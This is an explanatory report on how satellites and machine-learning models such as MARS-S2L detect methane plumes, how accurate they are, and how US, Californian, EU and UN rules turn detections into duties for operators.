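# Satellite and AI Methane Detection in Environmental Enforcement: Errors, Disputes, Trust and Lessons for Verification by Machine

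## How do satellites and machine learning find a methane leak?

Methane is a colourless greenhouse gas and the main component of natural gas. It escapes from oil and gas wells, pipelines, coal mines, landfills and livestock. It has caused roughly 30% of global warming since pre-industrial times, second only to carbon dioxide. Satellites can now detect individual leaks. Machine-learning models sort the images, and regulators, the United Nations and campaign groups use the results to notify the firms responsible or name them publicly.

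Methane leaks are worth finding because closing them slows warming within a decade or so. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI) in Washington estimates that methane's warming effect is about 80 times that of carbon dioxide over 20 years, and that methane stays in the air for 7 to 12 years, while carbon dioxide stays for hundreds.

A small number of sites also release a large share of the methane. *Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites inventories in which the largest 10% of oil and gas facilities account for about 40% of the sector's emissions. According to EESI, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory traced more than a third of California's methane to fewer than 0.2% of the state's oil and gas, manure and waste facilities. US rules set the threshold for a "super-emitter" at 100 kilograms of methane an hour.

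The super-emitters' share of total emissions is less settled than those figures suggest. The International Energy Agency's *Recent insights from methane emissions studies* cites an aircraft survey that put their share at about half of emissions in the New Mexico part of the Permian Basin, with a range of 37% to 73%. It also cites a study using fixed sensors at 940 production sites in seven US basins, which put the share at only 10–20%. Part of the gap may come from what each study covered. The 940 sites were all upstream, which leaves out much of the pipeline network, and pipeline leaks made up almost 40% of the persistent sources that one methane satellite, Tanager-1, found in its first year and a half. The share probably varies widely by basin and equipment, so a satellite programme that found every super-emitter would locate the sources of half the emissions in some places and perhaps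 a tenth in others.

### From sunlight to a methane map

A methane satellite measures sunlight that has passed down through the air, reflected off the ground and passed back up. Methane absorbs some of that light in the shortwave infrared, mainly at wavelengths around 1,650 and 2,300 nanometres, so a pixel over a leak is slightly darker at those wavelengths than it would otherwise be. The ground also varies in brightness, and this variation is usually far larger than the dimming from a plume. The retrieval, which is the calculation that turns measured light into a map of methane concentration, has to separate the two effects. Its method depends on how finely the instrument divides the light by wavelength.

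Some instruments record hundreds of narrow bands, so that each pixel comes with a detailed spectrum. For these the standard retrieval is the matched filter. Write *x* for the spectrum of one pixel, μ for the average spectrum of the background, Σ for the covariance matrix of the background (a table of how brightness at each wavelength normally varies along with brightness at every other), and *t* for the change in the spectrum that one unit of methane would cause, which comes from a simulation of the atmosphere. The estimated methane in the pixel is then

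$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,t}{t^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,t}$$

The calculation subtracts the average background and measures how closely the remainder matches methane's signature, giving little weight to wavelengths at which the ground varies a lot. It then divides by a scaling factor to express the result in units of methane, usually parts per million multiplied by metres of air (ppm-m).

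These sensors scan the ground with a row of detectors. Each detector records one column of the image and has its own small calibration faults, which can show up in the map as if they were gas. To prevent this, Bue, Lee and colleagues, most of them at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the non-profit Carbon Mapper, estimate the background separately for every column in *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025). *HyGAS* (2026), an open software platform for several satellites, does the same.

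Most of the resulting map is speckle. In typical airborne data, values under about 250 ppm-m are indistinguishable from instrument noise. A plume appears as a connected streak, strongest at its source and spreading downwind. Bue and colleagues also describe "false enhancements", patches with readings as high as a real plume's that are not caused by methane. Some surface materials absorb light much as methane does, and the heat of a gas flare can saturate the sensor or distort the background statistics. Bue and colleagues estimate that false enhancements cover 1–5% of the pixels in a typical scene, while plumes covered less than 1% in the airborne campaigns of 2018 to 2020. Because high readings alone are poor evidence of a plume, an analyst also has to look at the shape of the patch, the direction of the wind and whether the patch follows a road or a roof.

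Sentinel-2, a group of European satellites, and the American Landsat satellites take pictures of land for general use, and they record only a few wide bands. Two of these lie in the shortwave infrared, near 1,610 and 2,190 nanometres, and methane darkens the 2,190 band more. So the retrieval divides one band by the other. Bare rock and wet soil have different ratios even in clean air, and the retrieval corrects for this by dividing again, by the same ratio on an earlier day:

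$$\text{MBMP} = \frac{(R_{2190}/R_{1610})_{\text{today}}}{(R_{2190}/R_{1610})_{\text{earlier day}}}$$

The name stands for multi-band multi-pass. If a patch of desert had a ratio of 0.900 on the earlier day and has 0.873 today, dividing today's ratio by the earlier one gives 0.97, so about 3% of the expected light is missing from the band that methane affects most. A result of 1 would mean no change.

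The method assumes that nothing else changed between the two dates. Thin cloud, smoke, shadows and surface changes break that assumption and leave marks that look like gas. If the site was already leaking on the earlier day and the wind blew the same way, the division also cancels part of the later day's plume. When Mateo-Garcia and colleagues flagged every image with a large enough patch below 0.99, they wrongly flagged 69% of the images without a plume.

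### How MARS-S2L marks a plume

Machine learning fills that gap. The United Nations Environment Programme's International Methane Emissions Observatory runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which notifies governments and firms of large leaks. The MARS-S2L model sorts Sentinel-2 and Landsat images for the system.

Its developers first had to make the training data, since no large collection of real plumes in such images existed. They listed 1,315 sites where a leak was likely, drawing on coarse satellite maps of methane, databases of oil and gas equipment, earlier detections by finer instruments and the scientific literature. For each site they took images of a 2 by 2 kilometre square and discarded those with more than 50% cloud, shadow or missing data. Seven analysts then outlined every plume in the remaining images by hand, which could take five minutes per image. The finished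 dataset has 87,929 images from 2018 to 2024, of which 5,534 contain a plume.

The model is a U-Net, a design that came out of medical imaging. A U-Net shrinks an image in stages to pick up large patterns, then expands it back to full size, copying fine detail across at each stage so that it can make a prediction for each pixel. MARS-S2L has four shrinking stages and four expanding ones. Its input is a stack of 16 layers: six bands from the current image, the same six from the most similar cloud-free image of the previous three months, a cloud mask, the two-band retrieval described above, and the northward and eastward parts of the wind. The wind data help distinguish real plumes, which point downwind, from patches of unusual soil, which don't move with the wind.

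The model estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a plume. An image counts as a detection when at least 100 connected pixels (0.01 square kilometres) pass a probability cut-off, which is 0.5 by default.

Plumes are rare even at the listed sites, so the developers added simulated ones in training. They cut the methane map of a real plume out of one image and turned it to match the wind in a plume-free image from elsewhere. They then computed how much light that methane would absorb, given the angles of the sun and the satellite, and darkened the two shortwave infrared bands by that amount. They paired images only when the wind speeds differed by less than 1.5 metres a second, and added no plume where the wind exceeded 9 metres a second, because strong wind disperses a weak plume until it is invisible. About half of the training examples drawn this way carry a simulated plume.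 At places the model had never trained on, it found 78% of the plumes, against 47% for the same network trained without simulation, but it also raised false alarms more than twice as often.

Each day at 06:30 GMT, the system downloads new images and runs the model on them, covering about 3,800 sites and some 50,000 images a month. Analysts open the flagged images in a viewer that shows the model's output next to the physical retrieval, ordinary colour pictures from both dates, and past predictions for the site. They discard anything that looks like an artefact. Another analyst must confirm a plume before it goes into a notice.

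MARS-S2L thus narrows down the images that analysts need to check. Without it, an analyst would have to look through 22 times as many images to find 500 plumes, and the developers say it lets a team of five do work that would otherwise need dozens of people. Because a person checks every flag, a false alarm takes only a few minutes of an analyst's time, so the developers tuned the model to miss few plumes, even if that meant more false alarms.

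### From plume to emission rate

A notice also needs a number, because a firm or regulator will want to know how big the leak is. The image shows how much methane hangs in the air at one moment, in kilograms. The leak is a flow, in kilograms an hour. Wind connects the two, and the usual formula is the integrated mass enhancement method, which *Global Tracking and Quantification of Oil and Gas Methane Emissions* (2021) applied to Sentinel-2 plumes and *Analysis of Local Methane Emissions Using Near-Simultaneous Multi-Satellite Observations* (2025) to finer instruments:

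$$Q = \frac{\text{IME} \times U_{\text{eff}}}{L}$$

*Q* is the emission rate. IME, the integrated mass enhancement, is the total extra methane in the plume, calculated by multiplying the excess in each pixel by the pixel's area and adding up all the pixels inside the outline. *L* is a length for the plume, by convention the square root of its area. *U*<sub>eff</sub> is an "effective" wind speed, which researchers derive from the wind at 10 metres above the ground. Methane takes about *L* / *U*<sub>eff</sub> seconds to blow out of the visible plume, so a steady leak must replace the whole mass in that time.

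A hypothetical plume covers one square kilometre and holds 500 kilograms of extra methane, in a wind of 3 metres a second. For EnMAP, a German satellite that measures many narrow wavelength bands, the 2025 analysis uses an effective wind speed of *U*<sub>eff</sub> = 0.37 × wind + 0.69, which gives 1.80 metres a second. *L*, the square root of the plume's area, is 1,000 metres. The emission rate *Q* is 500 × 1.80 / 1,000 = 0.9 kilograms a second, or 3,240 kilograms an hour.

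If the wind was really 4 metres a second, the estimated rate rises by a fifth, to about 3,900, with no change to the image. Few leaking sites have a wind gauge that analysts can use, so the wind speed normally comes from a weather model. *Machine Learning for Methane Detection and Quantification from Space* (2024), a survey of the field, describes this as a significant weakness of the whole approach, because an error in the wind speed carries directly into the rate. In the worked example in HyGAS, a plume over a landfill in Buenos Aires, the software estimated the plume's mass at 98,859 kilograms, give or take 482 (half a per cent), and the wind at 2.68 metres a second, give or take 1.0. With the EnMAP formula above, that wind error alone changes the rate by about 22% either way.

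The estimated rate also depends on where the plume's outline is drawn. Bue and colleagues had four experts outline the same two candidate plumes. All four agreed that each was a real plume but disagreed about where it ended. If an outline covers 20% more area but hardly any more gas, *L* is about 10% longer and the estimated rate is about 9% lower.

In their reply to a reviewer of *Performance validation of the GHGSat Methane Constellation via controlled releases*, Ramier and colleagues (2026) explain that *U*<sub>eff</sub> is an empirical scaling factor rather than a true average of the wind acting on the plume. It also absorbs the effects of the arbitrary choice of *L* and the way the software draws the plume's outline. It holds only to the extent that calibration conditions resemble those in the field.

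The method works reasonably well on average. Ramier, who validates satellites for the Canadian company GHGSat, compared the company's estimates with metered releases of methane. The fitted slope was 0.93 with winds from a weather model and 0.96 with an on-site wind gauge. A slope of 1 would mean that estimates rise exactly in step with the true rate. Individual estimates scatter much more. In another recent test, described by the International Energy Agency, satellites, aircraft, drones and ground instruments measured the same metered releases, and their results differed by up to a factor of ten.

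### Finding the operator

The last step is the least automated. Pixels of 20 to 30 metres are usually fine enough to place the source at a particular facility, but there is no complete, current global database of who owns each well or compressor, and ownership changes often. MARS analysts compare the plume's starting point with infrastructure maps, commercial databases and earlier detections. They then write a report with a picture of the plume, the facility's name and location, its likely owner and operator, the estimated emission rate and the number of earlier detections there, and send it to a contact named by the country's authorities. By the end of February 2026, 2,776 MARS-S2L detections had gone through this process. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues say they cannot automate the whole chain because of the search for the operator.

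### What different satellites can detect

Whether a leak is found this way depends on which satellites pass over it. Coarse mappers such as the European TROPOMI instrument cover the globe every day, but they show raised methane over a region and seldom pinpoint a single facility. Their main use in finding leaks is to show where finer instruments should look.

Sentinel-2 and Landsat together photograph nearly every place on land about every two days, and the images are free, but they reliably show only very large leaks. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues estimate from analysts' 2024 findings that a leak has to reach 2.46 tonnes an hour for a 90% chance of detection in a Sentinel-2 image and 2.18 in a Landsat image. Both figures are more than 20 times the US super-emitter threshold, and they apply to deserts and other dry, bright ground. The satellites do much worse over dark water or under frequent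 cloud, which is one reason the MARS-S2L data contain few confirmed plumes from Russia or China.

GHGSat's satellites are designed only to find greenhouse gases. They measure a narrow range of wavelengths, from 1,600 to 1,700 nanometres, over a field of 12 by 12 kilometres, according to the European Space Agency's *About GHGSat*. Ramier and colleagues found that the satellites had a 50% chance of detecting a leak of 99 kilograms an hour in test conditions. Across conditions worldwide, the leak typically has to be about 160 kilograms an hour for the same chance of detection, a figure the paper's summary left out until a reviewer complained. The company had 16 satellites in September 2026, and two more reached orbit on 1 October, according to Pollution Online's *SFL Missions Inc. Confirms Successful Deployment* (2026). GHGSat chooses where to point the satellites and sells the data. According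 to its slides (2025), they make more than 500 observations a day and pass over a chosen site almost daily.

Tanager-1, which Planet Labs built for Carbon Mapper and launched in August 2024, records more than 400 narrow wavelength bands (Exterra JSC, *Tanager-1 Satellite and 36 SuperDoves Launched by SpaceX*). The International Energy Agency gives it a 90% chance of detecting leaks above about 100 kilograms an hour, depending on conditions. Tanager-2, which Planet designed to halve the time between passes, launched on the same rocket as the two new GHGSat satellites. It was already returning images by 5 November, according to Schmeisser and Gordon's *The More We Look, the More We Find* (2026). Carbon Mapper had published 15,200 plumes from 5,400 sources by the day Tanager-2 launched, according to its announcement, reprinted in Pollution Online as *Tanager 2 Launch To Scale Up Carbon Mapper's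 Methane Impact* (2026). Tanager data now also feed into MARS.

| | Sentinel-2 and Landsat | GHGSat | Tanager-1 and -2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General pictures of land | Greenhouse gases from single sites | Methane and carbon dioxide from single sites |
| Light recorded | A few wide bands, two of them useful for methane | Narrow range, 1,600–1,700 nm | More than 400 narrow bands |
| Pixel size | 20–30 m | 25–30 m | About 30 m |
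| Leak it can detect | 2,200–2,500 kg/h (90% chance, dry regions) | 99 kg/h in tests, about 160 kg/h worldwide (50% chance) | About 100 kg/h (90% chance, good conditions) |
| Passes | Nearly all land, about every two days | Chosen sites, near-daily at most | Chosen areas; Tanager-2 should halve the interval |
| Data | Free | Paid | Plumes published openly |

The detection limits in the table are not directly comparable, because a 50% chance of detection is an easier standard than a 90% chance and the groups measured their limits in different ways. These differences are far too small to explain the gap between general-purpose and purpose-built satellites.

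How often a satellite passes matters as much as its sensitivity, because many leaks come and go. One study of GHGSat data found coal sites emitting 47% of the time and oil and gas sites about 15%. At a site that emits 15% of the time, one pass has roughly a one in seven chance of detecting a leak, and ten passes on unrelated days have about an 80% chance, given clear skies and a large enough leak. Coverage is growing for this reason. Carbon Mapper's *The Tanager-2 Satellite Prepares for Launch* (2026) describes Tanager-2 as the second of five satellites. Oxford's *Planet and Carbon Mapper Plan SWIR-Only Tanager Satellite for Wider Methane Detection* (2026) reports plans for a version that would observe a strip 100 kilometres wide and cover five times the area of the present ones.

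### Four ways to count errors

Disputes over detections center on four quantities that are easy to confuse. Recall is the share of real plumes that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of plume-free images that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The base rate is the share of all examined images that contain plumes.

Suppose a system processes 1,000 images, of which 40 contain a plume (a base rate of 4%). Its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 8%, close to the published performance of MARS-S2L. It flags 32 of the 40 images with plumes and about 77 of the 960 without. Only 32 of its 109 flags are correct, a precision of 29%, even though it classifies more than 90% of all the images correctly.

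If the same system examines places where only 10 images in 1,000 contain a plume, it flags 8 of those 10 and about 79 of the other 990, so its precision falls to 9%. In the MARS-S2L test data, the share of images containing a plume (the base rate) was 5.7% at sites that also appear in the training data and 1.4% at new sites. A firm that receives a notice cares about precision, which can't be calculated from the false positive rate without also knowing the base rate.

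In the MARS-S2L tests, a "real plume" is one that human analysts found and agreed on. A leak too faint for them to see is not counted, so missing it cannot lower the model's recall. Controlled releases avoid this problem because researchers meter the gas and know when they released none. But the detection limit, the headline figure from these tests, is only recall for a leak of a given size. GHGSat's limit of 99 kilograms an hour does not measure false alarms, and Ramier and colleagues did not try to estimate a false alarm rate because their releases had produced only one.

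## Who acts on a detection, and what must the named firm do?

Nobody has to act on a detection unless a law requires it, and the legal duties vary widely. A 2024 American rule set out duties with exact deadlines, but the federal government has suspended those duties and proposed to abolish them. California has its own rules, the European Union relies mainly on firms to find their own leaks, and the United Nations can notify but not penalise. Anyone can also publish a plume and name the operator, but doing so has no legal force.

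| | Who tells the firm | What the firm must do | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Super Emitter Program (suspended until 22 January 2027) | The federal regulator, on a report from a certified outsider | Start investigating within 5 days and report within 15 | The regulator publishes its name and can seek penalties |
| California | The state air regulator | Inspect the site and repair leaks | State penalties |
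| EU Regulation 2024/1787 | Usually nobody, because the firm surveys its own sites | Attempt a repair within 5 days and finish within 30 | National fines, up to 20% of turnover |
| UN Methane Alert and Response System | UN analysts, through a contact in the government | Nothing, unless national law requires it | No penalty |
| Public naming | Map publishers, universities, campaign groups | Nothing | Bad publicity |

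### The US Super Emitter Program

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created the Super Emitter Program in the oil and gas rule it published on 8 March 2024. Under the program, outside groups rather than EPA search for leaks, and EPA passes their findings to the operators. The rule text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Subpart OOOOb* (2024), defines a super-emitter event as any emission at or near an oil and gas facility that a remote detection method estimates at 100 kilograms of methane an hour or more.

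That threshold is close to the smallest leak the best satellites can detect, so they will miss many leaks that qualify. The threshold applies to the estimated rate rather than the true rate. A notice has to state the uncertainty, but an estimate of 105 kilograms an hour, give or take 25, qualifies just as an estimate of 2,000 does.

Almost anyone may apply to become a "third-party notifier", including individuals, companies and campaign groups. The rule excludes the site's operator, EPA and any agency that enforces the rule on EPA's behalf. An applicant must, however, use a detection method that EPA has already approved and that works from a satellite, an aircraft or a mobile monitoring platform, so readings from fixed sensors do not count. The applicant must also submit a quality management plan, the work history of the person who will sign the notices, and written procedures for checking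 the data, the location and the operator's identity. A group without its own instruments can qualify by contracting with a firm that has them.

A notifier can start sending notices 15 days after EPA approves it. EPA can remove a notifier that persistently sends data with significant errors, such as the wrong operator's name, or that trespasses to get its readings. Operators have a narrow right to petition for a notifier's removal. EPA can also demand the records of every survey the notifier ran or sponsored, which would show how much it searched to find the plumes it reported.

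### From a notice to a report

A notifier has 15 days from the detection to submit a notice. The notice gives the coordinates to four decimal places of a degree (about 11 metres), an image of the plume and the estimated rate. It also names the owner or operator of every oil and gas facility within 50 metres of that point, which is less than the width of two Tanager-1 pixels. On a crowded oilfield, several firms could have facilities within that distance and receive a notice about the same plume.

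EPA then checks the notice for completeness and accuracy, but it does not have to confirm that the leak is real. It forwards every complete notice unless it finds something in it inaccurate "to a reasonable degree of certainty". It also posts the notice online without the operator's name, according to EPA's *Methane Super Emitter Program*. EPA adds the name when the operator's own report confirms it. If the deadline passes with no report, EPA intends to publish the name it reasonably believes to be correct.

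Suppose a satellite passes over a leaking compressor station on 1 March and the notifier uses its full 15 days, so the notice reaches EPA on 16 March. The rule sets no deadline for EPA's review, and EPA will still forward a notice that arrived on time even if the review runs past the fifteenth day. If the review takes two days, the operator gets the notice on 18 March. It must begin investigating by 23 March and report by 2 April, when the image is 32 days old.

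Many leaks come and go, and this one may have stopped by then. For this reason the investigation reaches back to the day of the detection. An operator with no oil and gas facility within 50 metres of the coordinates simply reports that, and its part is over. Any other operator must look for the source. The rule lists the ways to do so:

- check the maintenance log and any process changes since the detection;
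- check the data from flares and other control devices for faults over the same period;
- check any leak survey or continuous monitoring done since the detection;
- screen the whole site with an infrared camera, a handheld gas detector or another approved method.

The listed steps are optional at first, because the investigation "may include" them. But an operator that finds nothing must certify that it carried out every step that applied and that its equipment was not the source. Reporting that there was no leak therefore takes more work than reporting one.

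In the report, the operator identifies the source and states whether federal standards cover that equipment and whether the leak is still running. If the leak has stopped, the operator gives the date and time it ended, or an estimate. If it is still running, the operator gives its plan and target date for ending the leak, then updates the report within five business days after the leak ends. A responsible person signs the report under a warning that knowingly false statements can bring a fine or imprisonment.

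The section on super-emitters sets no general deadline for stopping a leak. It requires a repair only when the gas came from fugitive emission components (valves, connectors and similar parts that should not leak) at a well site, production facility or compressor station that the 2024 standards cover. The ordinary repair rules then apply. Flares and storage tanks have separate standards, which the operator may have broken. A large plume from maintenance, such as clearing liquid out of a gas well, may break no rule, in which case the firm only has to report it. The program mainly enforces the duty to respond. An operator that does not respond violates a Clean Air Act standard, and EPA can seek civil penalties of more than $100,000 a day.

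These duties depend on when a site was built or modified. Subpart OOOOb covers facilities built or modified after 6 December 2022. Companion sections impose similar duties, on narrower terms, on facilities dating from 2011 onwards. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart OOOO* (2012), for facilities built between August 2011 and September 2015, covers only individual well sites and compressor stations, not processing plants. Older facilities come under federal guidelines that take effect only through plans that each state writes. The 2024 rule required the states to include a super-emitter program in those plans.

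### Suspension and the proposal to rescind

The program began slowly. *EPA's Super Emitter Program* (Marsh, 2024), a presentation for the regulator, reported that by October 2024 nobody had applied to be a notifier, EPA had sent no notices, and one application to approve a detection method had come in. EPA later received some notices and replies, which it still publishes.

EPA then stopped the program on 31 July 2025, postponing it to 22 January 2027 through an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. According to the law firm GableGotwals, the agency relied on the "good cause" exception in the Administrative Procedure Act and planned to stop reviewing new detection methods during the postponement. EPA also gave the states more time to write their plans.

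Ten environmental groups challenged the decision the same day in the federal appeals court in Washington (Environmental Defense Fund, *Petition for Review*, 2025). After considering the comments, EPA confirmed the postponement in a final rule that took effect on 3 December 2025. At a hearing in the case, the judges seemed unsure that the agency had extended its deadlines properly, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*.

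EPA's next revision of the 2024 rule, in April 2026, covered only flaring and vent gas monitoring. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2026) noted that EPA did not explain in it why the agency could still regulate methane after concluding that it has no authority to regulate carbon dioxide from vehicles. Applying the same reasoning to oil and gas would undercut the legal basis for all of EPA's methane standards, including this program.

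On 7 October 2026, EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced a plan to end the super-emitter program at a meeting with oil and gas companies in New Mexico, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Set to Roll Back Methane Leak Controls on Oil and Gas* (2026). EPA issued the proposal on 27 October. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites legal concerns, doubts that the program is necessary and other practices that already alert operators to large leaks. States would also no longer have to run such programs. The $45 billion in promised savings in the fact sheet is for the whole package, which would also loosen the rules on flaring, closed vent systems and small wells, though some press coverage tied that figure to the super-emitter program.

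The program is therefore suspended but still law. EPA held hearings on 16 and 17 November and is accepting comments until 18 December, two days later than it first planned (Headwaters Wire, *EPA extends comment period on oil and gas proposal by two days*, 2026). Under the current text, the duties apply again on 22 January 2027 unless EPA acts first. That leaves five weeks after comments close, a short time to read the comments on a large package and issue a final rule. EPA could postpone the program again, but a second postponement without prior comment would be open to the objection now before the court. If the duties return in January, the program would probably restart with the detection methods that EPA had approved by mid-2025.

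### California and New Mexico

The federal suspension does not bind states that have their own rules. The California Air Resources Board amended its oil and gas methane regulation in 2023 to cover plumes that aircraft or satellites detect. When the board notifies an operator of such a plume, the operator must inspect the site and repair any leaks it finds. In 2025 the state committed $100 million to satellite data, including data from Tanager-1.

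California's regulator buys the images and sends the notices itself, without a certified third party. This removes a step that can take 15 days under the federal program. The agency itself also vouches for the detection, whereas EPA forwards a notice that a certified notifier has signed.

In November 2025 the board approved amendments to its landfill methane rule that require landfill operators, too, to respond to remotely detected plumes. The federal program covers only oil and gas.

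Campaigners in New Mexico want the state to set up its own super-emitter program. The state could gain a good deal from one if the aircraft survey was right to trace about half of emissions in its part of the Permian Basin to super-emitters. The Clean Air Act generally lets states regulate industrial sites more strictly than the federal government does, so the repeal of the federal program would not prevent New Mexico from creating its own.

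### The European Union

EU Regulation 2024/1787, in force since August 2024, depends much less on outside detection. Oil and gas operators in the EU must survey their own equipment at set intervals with instruments on the ground, and the leaks they must repair can be as small as a few grams an hour, a tiny fraction of the American threshold. If an operator cannot fix a leak at once, it must make a first attempt within five days and complete the repair within 30, with exceptions for reasons such as safety. The duty to repair starts when the firm finds the leak, whether or not a satellite has detected it.

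Outsiders have a smaller role. They can complain to the national authority, which can inspect the site. Each member state sets its own penalties, and fines for a company can reach 20% of its annual turnover. On paper, such fines are a far heavier threat than publication on an EPA website, but their effect depends on whether national authorities are willing to impose them.

Satellites matter more for the fuel that the EU imports, since European inspectors cannot visit a well in Algeria or Texas. The regulation provides for a global monitoring tool that uses satellite data and for a mechanism to raise super-emitters with the country concerned. It also puts pressure on foreign producers through their customers. Under the text adopted in 2024, importers must show from January 2027 that fuel under new contracts comes from producers whose monitoring matches EU standards. From August 2030 they must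 also show that its methane intensity, the methane released per unit of fuel produced, is below a maximum that the European Commission will set.

Efforts in 2026 to delay the regulation have made those dates less certain. A delay would matter most for imports, because the regulation affects foreign producers only when European buyers have to ask them for evidence.

### Notices and names without penalties

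The UN's Methane Alert and Response System works in any country that satellites can observe, including those where no law requires operators to look for leaks. It has no legal threshold, so its practical threshold is the smallest methane release the satellites can detect.

The UN can notify a government of a detection, but it cannot enter a site, order a repair or impose a fine. The government may pass the notice to its regulator, which may have those powers, or it may do nothing, so the response can differ from country to country. The UN can publish the detection whether or not the government acts.

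Groups with no official role can penalize a firm only by publishing what they find. Carbon Mapper maps the plumes it detects publicly, and a reader with a list of local wells and pipelines can often work out who runs the site. University researchers rank the largest plumes. Campaign groups write reports that name operators, often to persuade investors, gas buyers or a reluctant regulator to act. A firm can be named within days of the image, and no law requires it to investigate, repair or reply.

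Groups that publish detections in rankings or campaign reports do not have to meet the conditions that EPA set for its notifiers. They need no approved method, quality plan or signed certificate of accuracy. Some check their findings as carefully as a regulator would, but readers have to find that out for each group. These groups can also name the operator on the first day, whereas EPA withheld the name until the operator had answered or missed its deadline.

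The American suspension has made these unofficial channels more important. A satellite operator can still publish a plume over a Texas well site, but the owner has no duty to respond under the federal program, and the detection may lead to nothing more than an entry on a public map.

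## How often is a reported plume not there?

How often a reported plume is not there depends on whether a person has checked the image. Analysts who review the UN's model flags judge about 70% of them wrong for MARS-S2L and about 90% wrong for the model that the UN runs on images from finer instruments. Human analysts did much better in two blind tests with metered gas, never reporting methane when there was none. But those tests gave them only 37 chances to make that mistake, in a desert, at a spot they already knew about. Neither test measured the share of notices about plumes that never existed, which is the number a firm would most want.

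### What looks like methane

Things other than methane can also darken a pixel at the wavelengths a retrieval uses. Bue and colleagues found that most of their false detections came from patches about the size and shape of a real plume. Even specialists can struggle to tell these patches from gas.

Features of the ground cause many of these patches. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) lists roads, solar panels, mountain ranges and desert dunes as common causes. Water can cause them too. *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a GHGSat image of the test site in Arizona from a day when the researchers were releasing 401 kilograms of methane an hour. The methane map showed the plume, but also patches of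 similar strength along a body of water southwest of the site and a highway to the north. Such patches usually appear again on the next pass, which helps an analyst rule them out.

Other false plumes come from the instrument. A fault in one detector can leave a streak along the satellite's direction of travel that matches nothing on the ground. Flares are a harder problem because their heat can spread ripples across the map in both directions, and they stand exactly where an analyst expects a leak. When a flare goes out, though, the same stack becomes a real source of methane, often a large one. Sherwin's team likens its biggest release, nearly 1.5 tonnes an hour, to a medium-sized flare that has gone out.

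Sentinel-2 and Landsat also produce noisier methane maps over dark surfaces, which reflect little light. In the 2024 images that Mateo-Garcia and colleagues used, the surface around confirmed plumes reflected more than 25% of the shortwave light in dry regions, about 15% in Venezuela and below 5% offshore. Dark surfaces can be mistaken for methane, and they can also hide it. For example, a plume that drifts across a river may appear cut in half.

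Machine-learning models also make mistakes on unfamiliar land. Developers train them mostly on places with oil, gas, coal or waste sites, so a city or a mountain range may be unlike anything in the training images.

### Testing a model against analysts

Mateo-Garcia's team tested MARS-S2L on 43,529 images of 1,289 sites from 2024. Analysts had marked 1,813 plumes in these images. The model found 79% of the plumes and wrongly flagged 8% of the images without one. The simple method, a fixed cut-off on the two-band retrieval, found as many plumes but wrongly flagged 69% of the plume-free images. CH4Net, an earlier machine-learning model that the team retrained on the same data, found 47% of the plumes and wrongly flagged 10% of the plume-free images.

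The averages hide a good deal of variation between places.

| MARS-S2L, 2024 images | Images with a plume | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 4.2% | 79% | 8% | 31% |
| Sites in the training data | 5.7% | 79% | 7% | 41% |
| New sites | 1.4% | 78% | 8% | 13% |
| United States | about 2% | 85% | 4% | 27% |
| Egypt | about 1.4% | 75% | 8% | 12% |
| Venezuela | about 5% | 83% | 11% | 31% |
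| Syria | about 18% | 73% | 15% | 51% |

(The shares of images with a plume in the four countries are calculated from the published error rates.)

Syria has the highest false positive rate in the table but also the highest precision. Its precision is high because nearly one in five images there contained a plume. Over Egypt, the model was about half as likely as over Syria to flag an image without a plume, but plumes were so rare that only 12% of its flags were correct. Venezuela's percentages could come from a sample as small as 110 images with six plumes, so a few more images could change them a lot.

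The 697 new sites are the best guide to how the model performs in places it has never seen. Recall and the false positive rate barely changed there, but precision fell from 41% to 13% because the new sites leaked less often. A flag at a newly monitored site is therefore much more likely to be false than the error rates suggest.

All of these images show places where somebody had reason to expect a leak. To test MARS-S2L elsewhere, the team ran it on 10,434 clear images from around the world that other researchers had collected to study clouds. The team assumed that none of them contained a methane plume, so the 9.4% that the model flagged counted as false alarms. The simple method flagged 93%, so it is close to useless away from deserts. CH4Net flagged only 2%, but it also misses more than half of the plumes that analysts can see.

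At least two analysts inspected each plume in the test set, but nobody checked the sites on the ground, so the false positive rate measures how often the model reports a plume where the analysts saw none. A faint leak that the analysts overlooked would count as a false alarm if the model detected it, and an odd patch of soil that both the model and the analysts mistook for methane would count as a correct detection. The second error could happen fairly easily, because the analysts outlined plumes on the same two-band retrieval that the model takes as one of its inputs.

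### Rare plumes and many false flags

Precision follows from three numbers. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of all images that the model flags correctly, and the bottom adds the share it flags by mistake, *f*(1 − *b*). When *b* is small, nearly every image has no plume, so even a low false positive rate produces many false flags.

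The 2024 test set has 1,813 images with a plume and 41,716 without. At a recall of 0.79 and a false positive rate of 0.08, the model flags about 1,430 of the plumes and about 3,340 of the plume-free images. Of these roughly 4,770 flags, 30% are correct.

Users can make MARS-S2L stricter by raising its probability cut-off above the default of 0.5. The developers published results for three cut-offs on this test set. The counts below are their rates multiplied by the number of images.

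| Probability cut-off | Plumes found, of 1,813 | False flags, of 41,716 images | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (default) | 1,433 | 3,225 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 1,255 | 1,160 | 52% |
| 0.98 | 1,058 | 484 | 69% |

At the strictest setting, the false positive rate is 1.16%, which Mateo-Garcia and colleagues round to 0.01 in their main text. A rate of exactly 1% would give a precision of 72% and about 70 fewer false positives.

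At the strict setting, the false positive rate is near 1%, but almost a third of the flags are still wrong and the model misses 755 plumes (42%). The result would probably be worse at new sites, where fewer of the images contain a plume. Even with the same recall and false positive rate, only about 42% of flags there would be correct.

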